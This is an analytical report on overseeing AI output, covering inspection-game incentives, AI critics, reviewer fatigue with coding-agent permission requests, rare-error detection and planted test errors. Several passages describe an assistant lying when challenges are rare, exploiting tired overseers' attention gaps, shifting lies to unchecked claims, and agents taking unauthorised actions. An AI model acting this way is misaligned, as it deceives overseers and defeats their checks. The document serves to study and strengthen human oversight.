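In the basic inspection game, paying the inspector more for each catch reduces violations. The economist Luciano Andreozzi showed in 2004 that higher pay can increase them if the inspector moves first, setting an inspection rate that offenders then respond to. Such an inspector partly controls how many violations occur, and may prefer not to prevent them all because catching them earns money.

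Suppose a reviewer sets and announces the challenge rate for 1,000 claims a week. Checks are perfect and cost the reviewer $10 each, and each lie that gets through costs the reviewer $20 in reputation. The assistant gains from lying only if the challenge rate is below 10%. At 10.1%, it never lies, and the reviewer pays $1,010 for checks. At 9.9%, it lies in every claim, and the reviewer catches 99 lies and loses $19,010 on checks and reputation before any bounty. With no bounty, the reviewer therefore prefers the higher rate. With a $240 bounty for each lie caught, the lower rate earns the reviewer a net $4,750, although 901 lies go undetected. The reviewer does better with the lower rate once the bounty exceeds about $182.

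This result depends on the assumption that the reviewer moves first. Without it, a higher bounty would lower the deception rate, as in the basic game. One outsider among many also has little influence over the total amount of checking, so the danger is greatest when one firm does most of the challenging and decides how much to do. An organisation can avoid this danger by setting the challenge rate itself and paying the firm for each assigned check.

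### AI critics as paid challengers

Using an AI model as the challenger lowers the cost of looking for errors, but it can also produce many false accusations. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by AI. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, while finding about as many real bugs.

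In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested newer models on harder cases. The cases were programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The 110 faulty programs had passed the tests that the auditing models could see but failed hidden tests. The other 150 were correct. In most comparisons, each auditor read a program several times, and a serious objection in any reading counted as a flag. The last column shows what share of flags would be right if 10% of programs were faulty.

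| Auditor | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auditor from another company, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 17% |
| High-reasoning model from another company, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 25% |
| Stronger model from Anthropic, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 11% |
| Three auditors pooled, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% | 13% |

The Anthropic auditor may have detected more faults than its poor result suggests. When Dong also counted minor objections, it flagged 59% of faulty programs and 34% of correct ones, both more than the standard auditor. Adding one sentence that told the standard auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the share of faulty programs it flagged by 31 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 21. A critic's catch rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate.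 Many of the missed faults were also debatable. Two models reviewed the 57 faults that all three auditors missed and agreed that in 44 cases the written specification did not settle what the program should do.

At these rates, a bounty scheme would have to handle both false alarms and missed faults. Among 1,000 programs of which 100 are faulty, the standard auditor would flag 30 faulty programs and 144 correct ones. If a person then checked each flag for $10, finding a real fault would cost $58, compared with $100 for checking programs at random, but 70 faults would remain. Pooling all three auditors would catch about 18 more faults and add 180 false alarms. Only 9% of the additional flags would be right, hardly better than picking at random from the programs the standard auditor had passed.

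With a $240 bounty and a $50 penalty for each false alarm, the standard auditor's owner would break even, not counting computing costs. With a smaller penalty, the owner could profit by submitting every flag and leaving the organisation to sort them. A larger penalty would push the owner to filter the flags first or stop taking part.

AI-generated reports have already overwhelmed some public bug bounty programmes. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, which meant investigating more than 20 reports for each real flaw. In March 2026 the bounty company HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had increased submissions beyond what its reviewers could handle. Requiring a deposit with each report, as rollups do, would discourage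 careless submissions.

More detailed instructions do not reliably make critics more careful. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that they can make a model more likely to find fault with correct code and to defend the mistake persuasively. Adding more critics may not help either if they share a blind spot. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, which a single practical test then disproved. Where such a test is possible, a bounty scheme should require challengers to submit one that the organisation can run automatically, so that rejecting a false accusation takes a few seconds of computing instead of an expert's time.

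## Measuring and limiting overseer fatigue

When no automatic test can settle a challenge, a person has to read the claim and judge it, and people tend to read less carefully as the claims pile up. In the research office, every check so far has cost $10 and exposed a lie with probability 0.8. If the overseer tires, each check also makes later ones less likely to expose a lie. The strain on attention then grows with each check, and it appears in the model mostly as a falling detection probability d.

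Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers who oversee AI coding agents, which write software and run commands. Many of these agents ask for permission before they act, and each time the programmer faces a small version of the choice between accepting an AI's claim and challenging it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, which used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each command,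 blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, because testers who had seen few requests still approved about five in six dangerous commands. The size of the decline is uncertain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

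The experiment has other limits. Anthropic published it to support a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own files, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check can catch more dangerous commands just by blocking more commands overall. The experiment also tested commands, not factual claims. A reviewer can see a dangerous command on the screen but has to look up a citation to find out that it was invented.

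Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people still use their judgement when a decision is large enough to be worth it, although they may also reject a plan simply because they want something different. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

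### What low detection does to deterrence

These figures can illustrate how fatigue would affect the research office. If the false-accusation penalty is zero, the break-even deception rate is c/(db). As before, the AI stops gaining from lies when q × d, the chance that a lie is both challenged and exposed, reaches g/(g + F). This threshold is 10% with a lie penalty of 9 and 5% with a penalty of 19.

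| Detection probability d | Break-even deception rate | Challenge rate needed, F = 9 | Challenge rate needed, F = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (automated check) | 4.7% | 11% | 6% |
| 0.80 (running example) | 5.2% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 0.17 (testers early in a session) | 25% | 59% | 29% |
| 0.05 (testers after 50 requests) | 83% | No rate is enough | 100% |

Challenging 59% of claims would take 98 hours a week. The office has time to challenge only 24%, so at d = 0.17 the assistant would gain on average from lying, and the deception rate would rise well above the break-even 25%. At d = 0.05 and a penalty of 9, a lie still gains the assistant 0.5 points on average even when the office challenges every claim. Raising the penalty to 19 removes that gain, but only if the office challenges every claim.

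A tired overseer who skims also spends less on each check, which can make the break-even formula misleading. If the overseer glances at a claim for ten seconds, at a cost of 17 cents, and exposes 5% of lies, the formula gives a break-even deception rate of only 1.4%. But even if the overseer glanced at every claim, q × d could not exceed 5%, so with a penalty of 9 the assistant would lie whenever it could. A designer therefore has to confirm that the overseer can reach the required challenge rate before relying on the formula.

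Averages can also hide the problem. Suppose d is 0.8 in the morning and 0.2 late in the afternoon, and the office challenges 24% of claims throughout. That rate looks sufficient, because the average d of 0.5 requires a challenge rate of only 20%. But a lie checked in the afternoon gains the assistant 0.52 points on average. If the overseer shuffles the day's claims before checking them, a lie costs the assistant 0.2 points on average, whenever it is told.

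Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how a model could come to exploit gaps in a tired overseer's attention. A tired person approves confident, fluent work quickly. If developers treat those approvals as success, training favours whatever is easiest to skim. A model that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could also choose its explanations or timing accordingly. Mitchell and colleagues argue this from incentives and do not test it on a trained model.

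### Approvals of AI-written code over months

Fatigue within a session is different from habituation, a gradual loss of attention over weeks or months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for it among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months. A review could approve a change, ask for corrections or only comment.

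| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, first and second half of each person's reviews | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approvals, first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments on the code per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait for a review, first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Yu and colleagues compared these approvals with reviews of human-written code in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the AI agents' changes and 37.8% of the human ones. The approval rate for AI code rose to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human code fell to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

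Approvals could also have risen because the AI code got better. The comparison with human code doesn't rule this out, because improving agents would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, but they favour habituation because approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and because the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most.

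Neither point is decisive. A reviewer's later reviews also happen on later dates, so it is hard to separate experience from time. Better code also needs fewer comments. The longer wait is consistent with a growing backlog, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. It seems fair to conclude that reviewers looked less closely, but not that they missed more faults, so the study gives no estimate of d for the model.

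A laboratory study comes closer to measuring d. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some faults made the supplied tests fail, while others were silent, meaning the tests still passed. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

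Scrutiny also seemed to fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall the programmers did no better on silent faults after a visible failure than before one, so a larger test is needed to establish how quickly scrutiny fades.

### Experts who stay accurate

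Research on the loss of vigilance goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Laboratory experiments found similar declines, and regulators responded by limiting how long people may screen baggage or medical samples without a break. The largest study of working experts, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no such decline in detection. It analysed the mammograms of more than a million women. Two of 360 experts read each woman's mammograms, setting their own pace and choosing their own breaks.

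The experts found as many cancers late in a run of 200 cases as at the start. They also raised fewer false alarms, as the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. To check whether easier cases came later, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the two experts read the same batches in opposite orders, and the call-back rate fell in both. The screening programme found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 came to light within three years, so detection was about 81%, although only one woman in a hundred had cancer.

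Food safety inspectors do become more lenient over the day. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel in which the expected number of violations cited fell by 3.2% with each further inspection in a day, or about 15% between the first restaurant and the sixth. This decline is proportionally much smaller than the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

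Breast screening experts differ in many ways from programmers who click through permission requests, so we cannot say which difference matters most. The experts were doing the job they had trained for, and a missed cancer has serious consequences. The permission requests interrupted the programmers while they were working on something else. An organisation that wants d to stay near 0.8 would do well to make checking somebody's main job.

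Shorter reviews and rising approval rates are reasons to investigate, but neither measures d. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. In the programming study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although the longer figure includes the time taken to make the repair. In the mammogram study, however, the screening experts sped up by a quarter, from 74 to 55 seconds per case, without losing accuracy. To measure d, an organisation needs claims whose truth it already knows, such as errors it has planted.

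### When sending more to the reviewer makes things worse

If people tire, an overseer who reviews everything may catch less than one who reviews selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a coding agent. A program called a guard gives each of 125 actions a risk score, sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer and lets the rest proceed. The simulated reviewer stops a dangerous action with probability

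r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
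|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the guard sends the reviewer more actions, a pattern Turan calls an inverted U. A guard that sends too few lets dangerous actions through itself, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out when the dangerous ones arrive.

Turan states clearly that this result is about a model, not people. The fatigue curve was not fitted to real reviewers, and one person judged which actions counted as dangerous. Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which trains a system to decide which cases to pass to a human expert, taking into account that the expert's performance declines as their workload grows.

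The result also depends on the order of the work. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, the extra, less risky ones would come at the end, too late to tire the reviewer before an important decision. With this curve, sending more actions for review would then never let more danger through. A coding agent usually needs its answer immediately, so the reviewer can't sort its requests, but an overseer who receives a week's claims together can sort them by risk.

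Random challenges are different again, because deterrence depends on q × d, the chance that a claim is checked times the chance that a check detects a lie. Suppose the research office's overseer has a capacity of 25 checks a day, and the fatigue curve multiplies the usual d of 0.8. At 25 checks a day, or 12.5% of claims, q × d is 10%. At 48 a day, the most the office can manage, average detection drops to 0.71 but q × d rises to 17%, so the later checks still add to deterrence, though each adds less.

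The same curve can be used to estimate the cost of fatigue in dollars. Suppose the overseer has done 29 checks today, has 20 more to do, and 10% of claims are false. One extra check now has a 72% chance of exposing the claim if it is false, so the check is worth about $17 on average, against a direct cost of $10. But it also lowers the detection probability of each of the 20 later checks by 1.6 percentage points, which costs about $7.70. That reduces the benefit to $9.60, slightly less than the direct cost, so the check is worthwhile only if fatigue is ignored.

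### Fewer and larger decisions

Developers largely agree that approval fatigue is a problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have told the US government that it is a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should reach a person. Too many requests can also lead people to stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

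Overseers can instead check at intervals. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested this with 48 people who supervised agents through multi-step tasks and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time when the agent paused at chosen points than when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the pauses. The pauses saved time because people caught errors before they spoiled later steps. The experiment does not show whether people would catch more deception this way.

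Cutting the number of requests does not by itself make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The table shows how often they stopped those seven.

| How the assistant sought permission | Requests per person | Unauthorised actions stopped |
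|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An automated check passed the actions it judged safe | 10 | 53.9% |
| It followed rules the person had written in advance | 10.9 | About 40% |

The automated check passed none of the seven unauthorised actions, so every miss in the second group was a person's decision. People who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Yan's sessions involved only about two minutes of decisions, which is probably too short to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out that fewer requests would help in a long session. It does count against the idea that people will use the time they save to examine the remaining requests more carefully.

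The information shown with each request seems to matter more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the request was to send a file to an approved auditor, but the agent had built the file from data the user had said not to share. When the screen showed only the request, people approved 55% of the unsafe actions. When it also showed the original instruction, the file's history and the combined effect of sending it, they approved 24%. A plain log of the same facts brought the figure down to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the added information.

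In the model's terms, the fuller screen raised d from 0.45 to 0.76, which lowers the challenge rate needed in the research office from 22% to 13%. But the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, so total decision time would rise by about a fifth even with fewer challenges. People also refused slightly more of the legitimate actions. Fuller requests make sense when interruptions are the main burden, or when people catch so little with a bare request that no challenge rate would deter lying. The research office could do something similar by grouping claims that rest on the same source and showing the relevant passages beside them.

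### Rotation, breaks and load limits

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, so that no one reviews too large a share of the AI's work, and checking long runs of approvals a second time. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and shifts. The proposals are sensible, but neither paper tests them.

The direct evidence on breaks is discouraging. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had airport security officers screen X-ray images of baggage for an hour in a simulation. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, and the breaks had no effect on it. In the mammogram study, experts who returned from a break called back more women but did not find more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that breast screening experts should choose how long their sessions last.

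Rotation also has a drawback, because replacements may know less. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. If the research office's best reviewer has a d of 0.8 when fresh and 0.6 when tired, handing the work to a fresh colleague with a d of 0.5 would make detection worse. Rotation makes the most sense among reviewers of similar skill.

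An organisation should base its load limit on its own records. If reviewers catch a smaller share of known errors after 30 checks, it has a reason to stop at 30 or to leave the least important claims until last. If the share doesn't drop, a limit only reduces the challenge rate. The 50 requests in Anthropic's experiment are a poor guide for citation checks, because each check takes minutes and doesn't interrupt other work.

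### Automated first checks

An automated check does not tire, and it can cover every claim. If it does, q is 100%, and a d of just over 10% is enough to deter lying in the research office, provided that each lie has the same chance of exposure. The 89% in Anthropic's experiment is far above that.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among Claude Code sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that the automated check is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for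 more independent confirmation.

An independent test on harder cases, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gave much less favourable results. The automated checks in three coding agents, including Claude Code, approved 54% to 93% of actions that exceeded the user's authority when the request didn't state its limits, and 8% to 26% when it did. This gives the research office a reason to write down what counts as an acceptable source before using a program to enforce it.

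Misses like these are systematic, which weakens deterrence. If the automated check exposes 89% of lies overall but never catches a real quotation used misleadingly, an assistant in training can learn to lie in that way and gain a full point each time, so someone else has to look for such lies.

A person who glances at what the automated check has passed will add very little. In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. The office would do better to have the program check all 1,000 claims and the overseer spend a full ten minutes checking each claim in a random sample of those it passes. With a d of 0.8 for the lies the program misses, a sample of 12.5% would be enough to deter them.

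## Keeping overseers checking when errors are rare

A reviewer who samples claims that a good program has passed will rarely find anything wrong. If 100 of the research assistant's 1,000 claims are false and the program catches 89 of them, only 11 of the remaining 911 are false, or 1.2%. Errors are also rare when the assistant has become honest. In both cases, the reviewer spends as long on each check as before but is much less likely to find an error, so each check is less worthwhile. People are also worse at spotting errors when errors are rare, a separate problem that needs a partly different remedy.

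### Why diligence becomes more expensive

Suppose the office pays the reviewer a bonus for each claim that is correct after review, and the reviewer corrects every error that a check exposes. A check costs the reviewer $10 and exposes 80% of false claims. If a share x of claims is false, checking a claim raises the chance that it ends up correct by 0.8x. The reviewer's expected gain from a check is then 0.8x times the bonus, which covers the $10 cost only if the bonus is at least $12.50/x. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% therefore raises the minimum bonus from $125 to $1,250.

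The office could instead pay a bounty only for errors the reviewer finds. The bounty has to be as large as the bonus, but the office pays it far less often.

| Share of claims that are false | Bonus or bounty needed | Average pay per check with the bonus | Average pay per check with the bounty | Errors found in 240 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 | $122.50 | $10 | 19 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $1,247.50 | $10 | 2 |
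| 0.1% | $12,500 | $12,497.50 | $10 | 0.2 |

The bounty is cheaper on average, but it makes the reviewer's income erratic. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who makes 240 checks a week would receive one payment of $12,500 about every five weeks. Bounties also require nearly perfect verdicts. If one true claim in ten is wrongly judged false, as in the earlier examples, a reviewer who challenges everything at a 1% error rate collects about 12 bounties on true claims for every one on a false claim.

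In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may do best to delay a better AI system, accept its occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps reviewers engaged. This can be true even when the better system and a careful reviewer would together produce the best results.

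There is some evidence that people respond this way. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically accept its choice of candidate. That fits the theory, though the recruiters may have just trusted the weaker system less.

Bastani and Cachon recommend AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If all the office's errors were in a known tenth of the claims, the error rate there would be 10%, and a $125 bonus would again be enough. This works for honest mistakes, but a strategic assistant would move its lies to the other nine tenths. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also suggests making inspection easier. By the formula above, a check would have to cost a tenth as much to make up for a tenfold fall in errors.

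Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result about pay that depends only on the accuracy of the final output. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/(error rate). Under more elaborate rules, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and random spot checks, the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but its proven minimum grows much more slowly. For a risk-neutral reviewer, that minimum only doubles when errors fall from 10% to 1%.

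The proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, so an organisation that knows its error rate may be able to find a better rule. If 1% of 2,000 claims are wrong, about 20 errors would remain if the reviewer did nothing and about four if the reviewer checked everything. That difference is large enough to base pay on, but to measure it the organisation has to find out how many of the 2,000 reviewed claims are correct, which is the work it hired the reviewer to do.

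The model also excludes negative pay. Fining the reviewer $1,250 for each missed error would create the same incentive as the bonus and cost the office much less, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

### Why people overlook rare errors

Even a motivated reviewer can still miss a rare error. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

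If reviewers of AI claims behaved like Wolfe's observers, d would fall from 0.93 to 0.70, and the challenge rate needed would rise from 10.8% to 14.3% in the research office and from 27% to 37% in the game. However, these tasks involve pictures, whereas checking a citation mostly involves following a procedure, so the results may not apply. The breast screening experts' results also show that rarity does not always ruin detection.

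*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People demanded more evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. There was no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other items. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in how much evidence people demanded, which suggests that the average overstates the effect. The shift was also larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. In most cases this feedback confirmed that there was no target, which probably strengthened their expectation of finding none. An office should therefore avoid telling its reviewers after every claim that they were right to find no error.

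Motivation helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but how common a target was still mattered more than its reward. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which rewards might influence but cannot fully control.

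Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven other remedies, including slowing searchers' responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of trials with feedback and frequent targets improved detection of rare targets. This also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the task instead, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, and in one condition the experimenters mixed in 50 more trials that always contained a T and gave feedback. Students in that condition found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, with almost no false alarms.

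The next experiment used two possible targets, T and O. Detection of a letter improved more when the planted trials contained it more often, and did not improve if they never contained it. In a third experiment, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at items resembling the letter planted most often but did not inspect more items, so the earlier looks may explain the improvement.

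Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had less success. They compared two ways of using the same number of readings. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person read every image, along with extra images containing planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With more realistic images, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with targets from images without them. In their first experiment, planting also increased the time people spent on images without a target from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. Only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment, so Chen and Howe could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a designer should expect planted errors to raise d, but also to make checking slower and lead to more false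 accusations.

### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) shows that planted errors can also give overseers a reason to check. In its example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she paid him for reporting a mismatch, he would report one without counting, and a flat wage would give him no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

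Rahman calculates how much to pay a monitor who watches a worker, when watching costs the monitor $1. If the worker never shirked, the monitor would have no reason to watch, so the owner secretly tells the worker to shirk, say, 5% of the time. The monitor gets 1/0.95, or about $1.05, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.05, or $20, for correctly reporting shirking. A monitor who watches earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting the cost of watching. A monitor who always gives the same report without watching also earns $1 on average, so slightly higher payments make watching the better choice.

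In the inspection game, an overseer who has not committed to a checking rule has reason to check only because the AI sometimes lies. Planted errors can provide that reason instead. With no false-accusation penalty, the office's reviewer breaks even on checking when 5.2% of claims are false, so planting errors in slightly more than that share makes checking worthwhile even if the assistant never lies. If the office plants errors in 4% of claims, the reviewer has reason to check every claim once lies make up more than about another 1.2%. The office must keep verdicts on planted errors out of the assistant's training, or it will penalise the assistant for lies it did not tell.

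Airports already test screeners this way. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who reports the picture learns at once that it was a test, and US screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. Rahman gives other examples, such as shops that hire people to pose as customers and police departments that drop wallets of marked money near officers.

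Yin and colleagues apply the idea to people who review AI output. With a set probability, called the planting rate, the system shows the reviewer an answer known to be wrong and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. In their simplest case, the reviewer's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the planting rate times the bonus. A 4% planting rate and a bonus of 20 produce an effort of 0.8, whether the AI is wrong in 10% of cases or almost never.

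In simulations, the scheme was combined with a better choice of which items to review. It reached the same statistical precision as methods without planted errors for about 80% less money on survey data and 70% less on protein data. The simulated workers responded to pay as the theory assumes, so these savings follow from the model and are not evidence of how people would behave.

### An example with four planted errors in a hundred

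Suppose that of every 100 claims the office's reviewer receives, one contains a real error and four contain planted ones. Each planted error costs $15 to prepare, and the reviewer gets a bounty for each error, real or planted, that they find and correct.

| Per 100 checks | No planted errors | Four planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a check with a $240 bounty | $1.92 | $9.60 |
| Bounty needed to cover a $10 check | $1,250 | $250 |
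| Average total of bounties at that level | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance that a careful reviewer earns nothing | 45% | 2% |
| Cost of preparing planted errors | $0 | $60 |
| Reviewer's time spent on planted errors | $0 | $40 |

Planting errors multiplies the reward for checking by five without increasing the reviewer's average pay. It also makes the reviewer's income much steadier, and it costs the office about $1 per check. The office should require a correction for each flagged error, such as the right page number, because a reviewer paid only for flagging errors could flag every claim.

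If the office paid only for planted errors, the bounty would have to be $312.50. That amount would stay the same however accurate the assistant became, and the reviewer would no longer earn anything when a true claim was wrongly judged false.

The planted errors also let the office measure d, but the estimate takes many checks to become useful. After 500 checks, a reviewer who had found 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

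### Objections to planting errors

Keeping reviewers alert can cost more than it saves. With planted errors, 100 checks cost $1,060 and catch 0.8 real errors on average, which saves $192 if each would have done $240 of harm. If those errors are honest mistakes, the office would do better to check less and accept them. Paying people to stay alert makes sense when a missed error costs more than about $1,325, or when the checks keep the assistant honest. The office's random challenges can deter lies, but only if the reviewer makes them.

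Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. Suppose two of the four are obvious at a glance, so the reviewer collects those bounties without checking anything. About 3% of the other 98 claims are false. With the $250 bounty, checking one of them earns about $6 on average and costs $10, so the reviewer skips them all. Because the reviewer found half the planted errors, the office concludes that d is 0.5, when for real errors it may be close to zero.

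Partial recognition of planted errors does less damage. Yin and colleagues show that a reviewer's effort depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary claim contains a planted error. In the simplest case they consider, if that estimate is a fifth too low, effort falls by a fifth. They suggest getting planted errors either by altering the AI's answers, which is easy to do in quantity but may leave recognisable traces, or by reusing mistakes that the AI made and someone corrected.

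Reused mistakes look natural, but they include only the kinds that somebody caught. The experiment with two letters suggests that reviewers would get no better at finding other kinds, and training that rewards undetected lies would push an assistant toward those. The office should therefore also write planted errors of kinds it fears but has never found, such as real quotations used misleadingly.

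Rahman also points out that if the worker tells the monitor what the owner's instruction was, both can stop making an effort. Reviewers who shared their lists of planted errors could likewise stop checking, so each reviewer should get different errors.

Planting errors may also damage trust, though there is little direct evidence on this. The practice does not seem to need secrecy. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets, reasoning that nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic, and the participants still became more willing to report a target. An office can likewise tell reviewers that it plants errors and how often, without revealing where the errors are. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that improved detection through false feedback, by telling people they had missed targets that were never there. This is harder to defend, because a reviewer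 who discovered it would have reason to doubt all later feedback.

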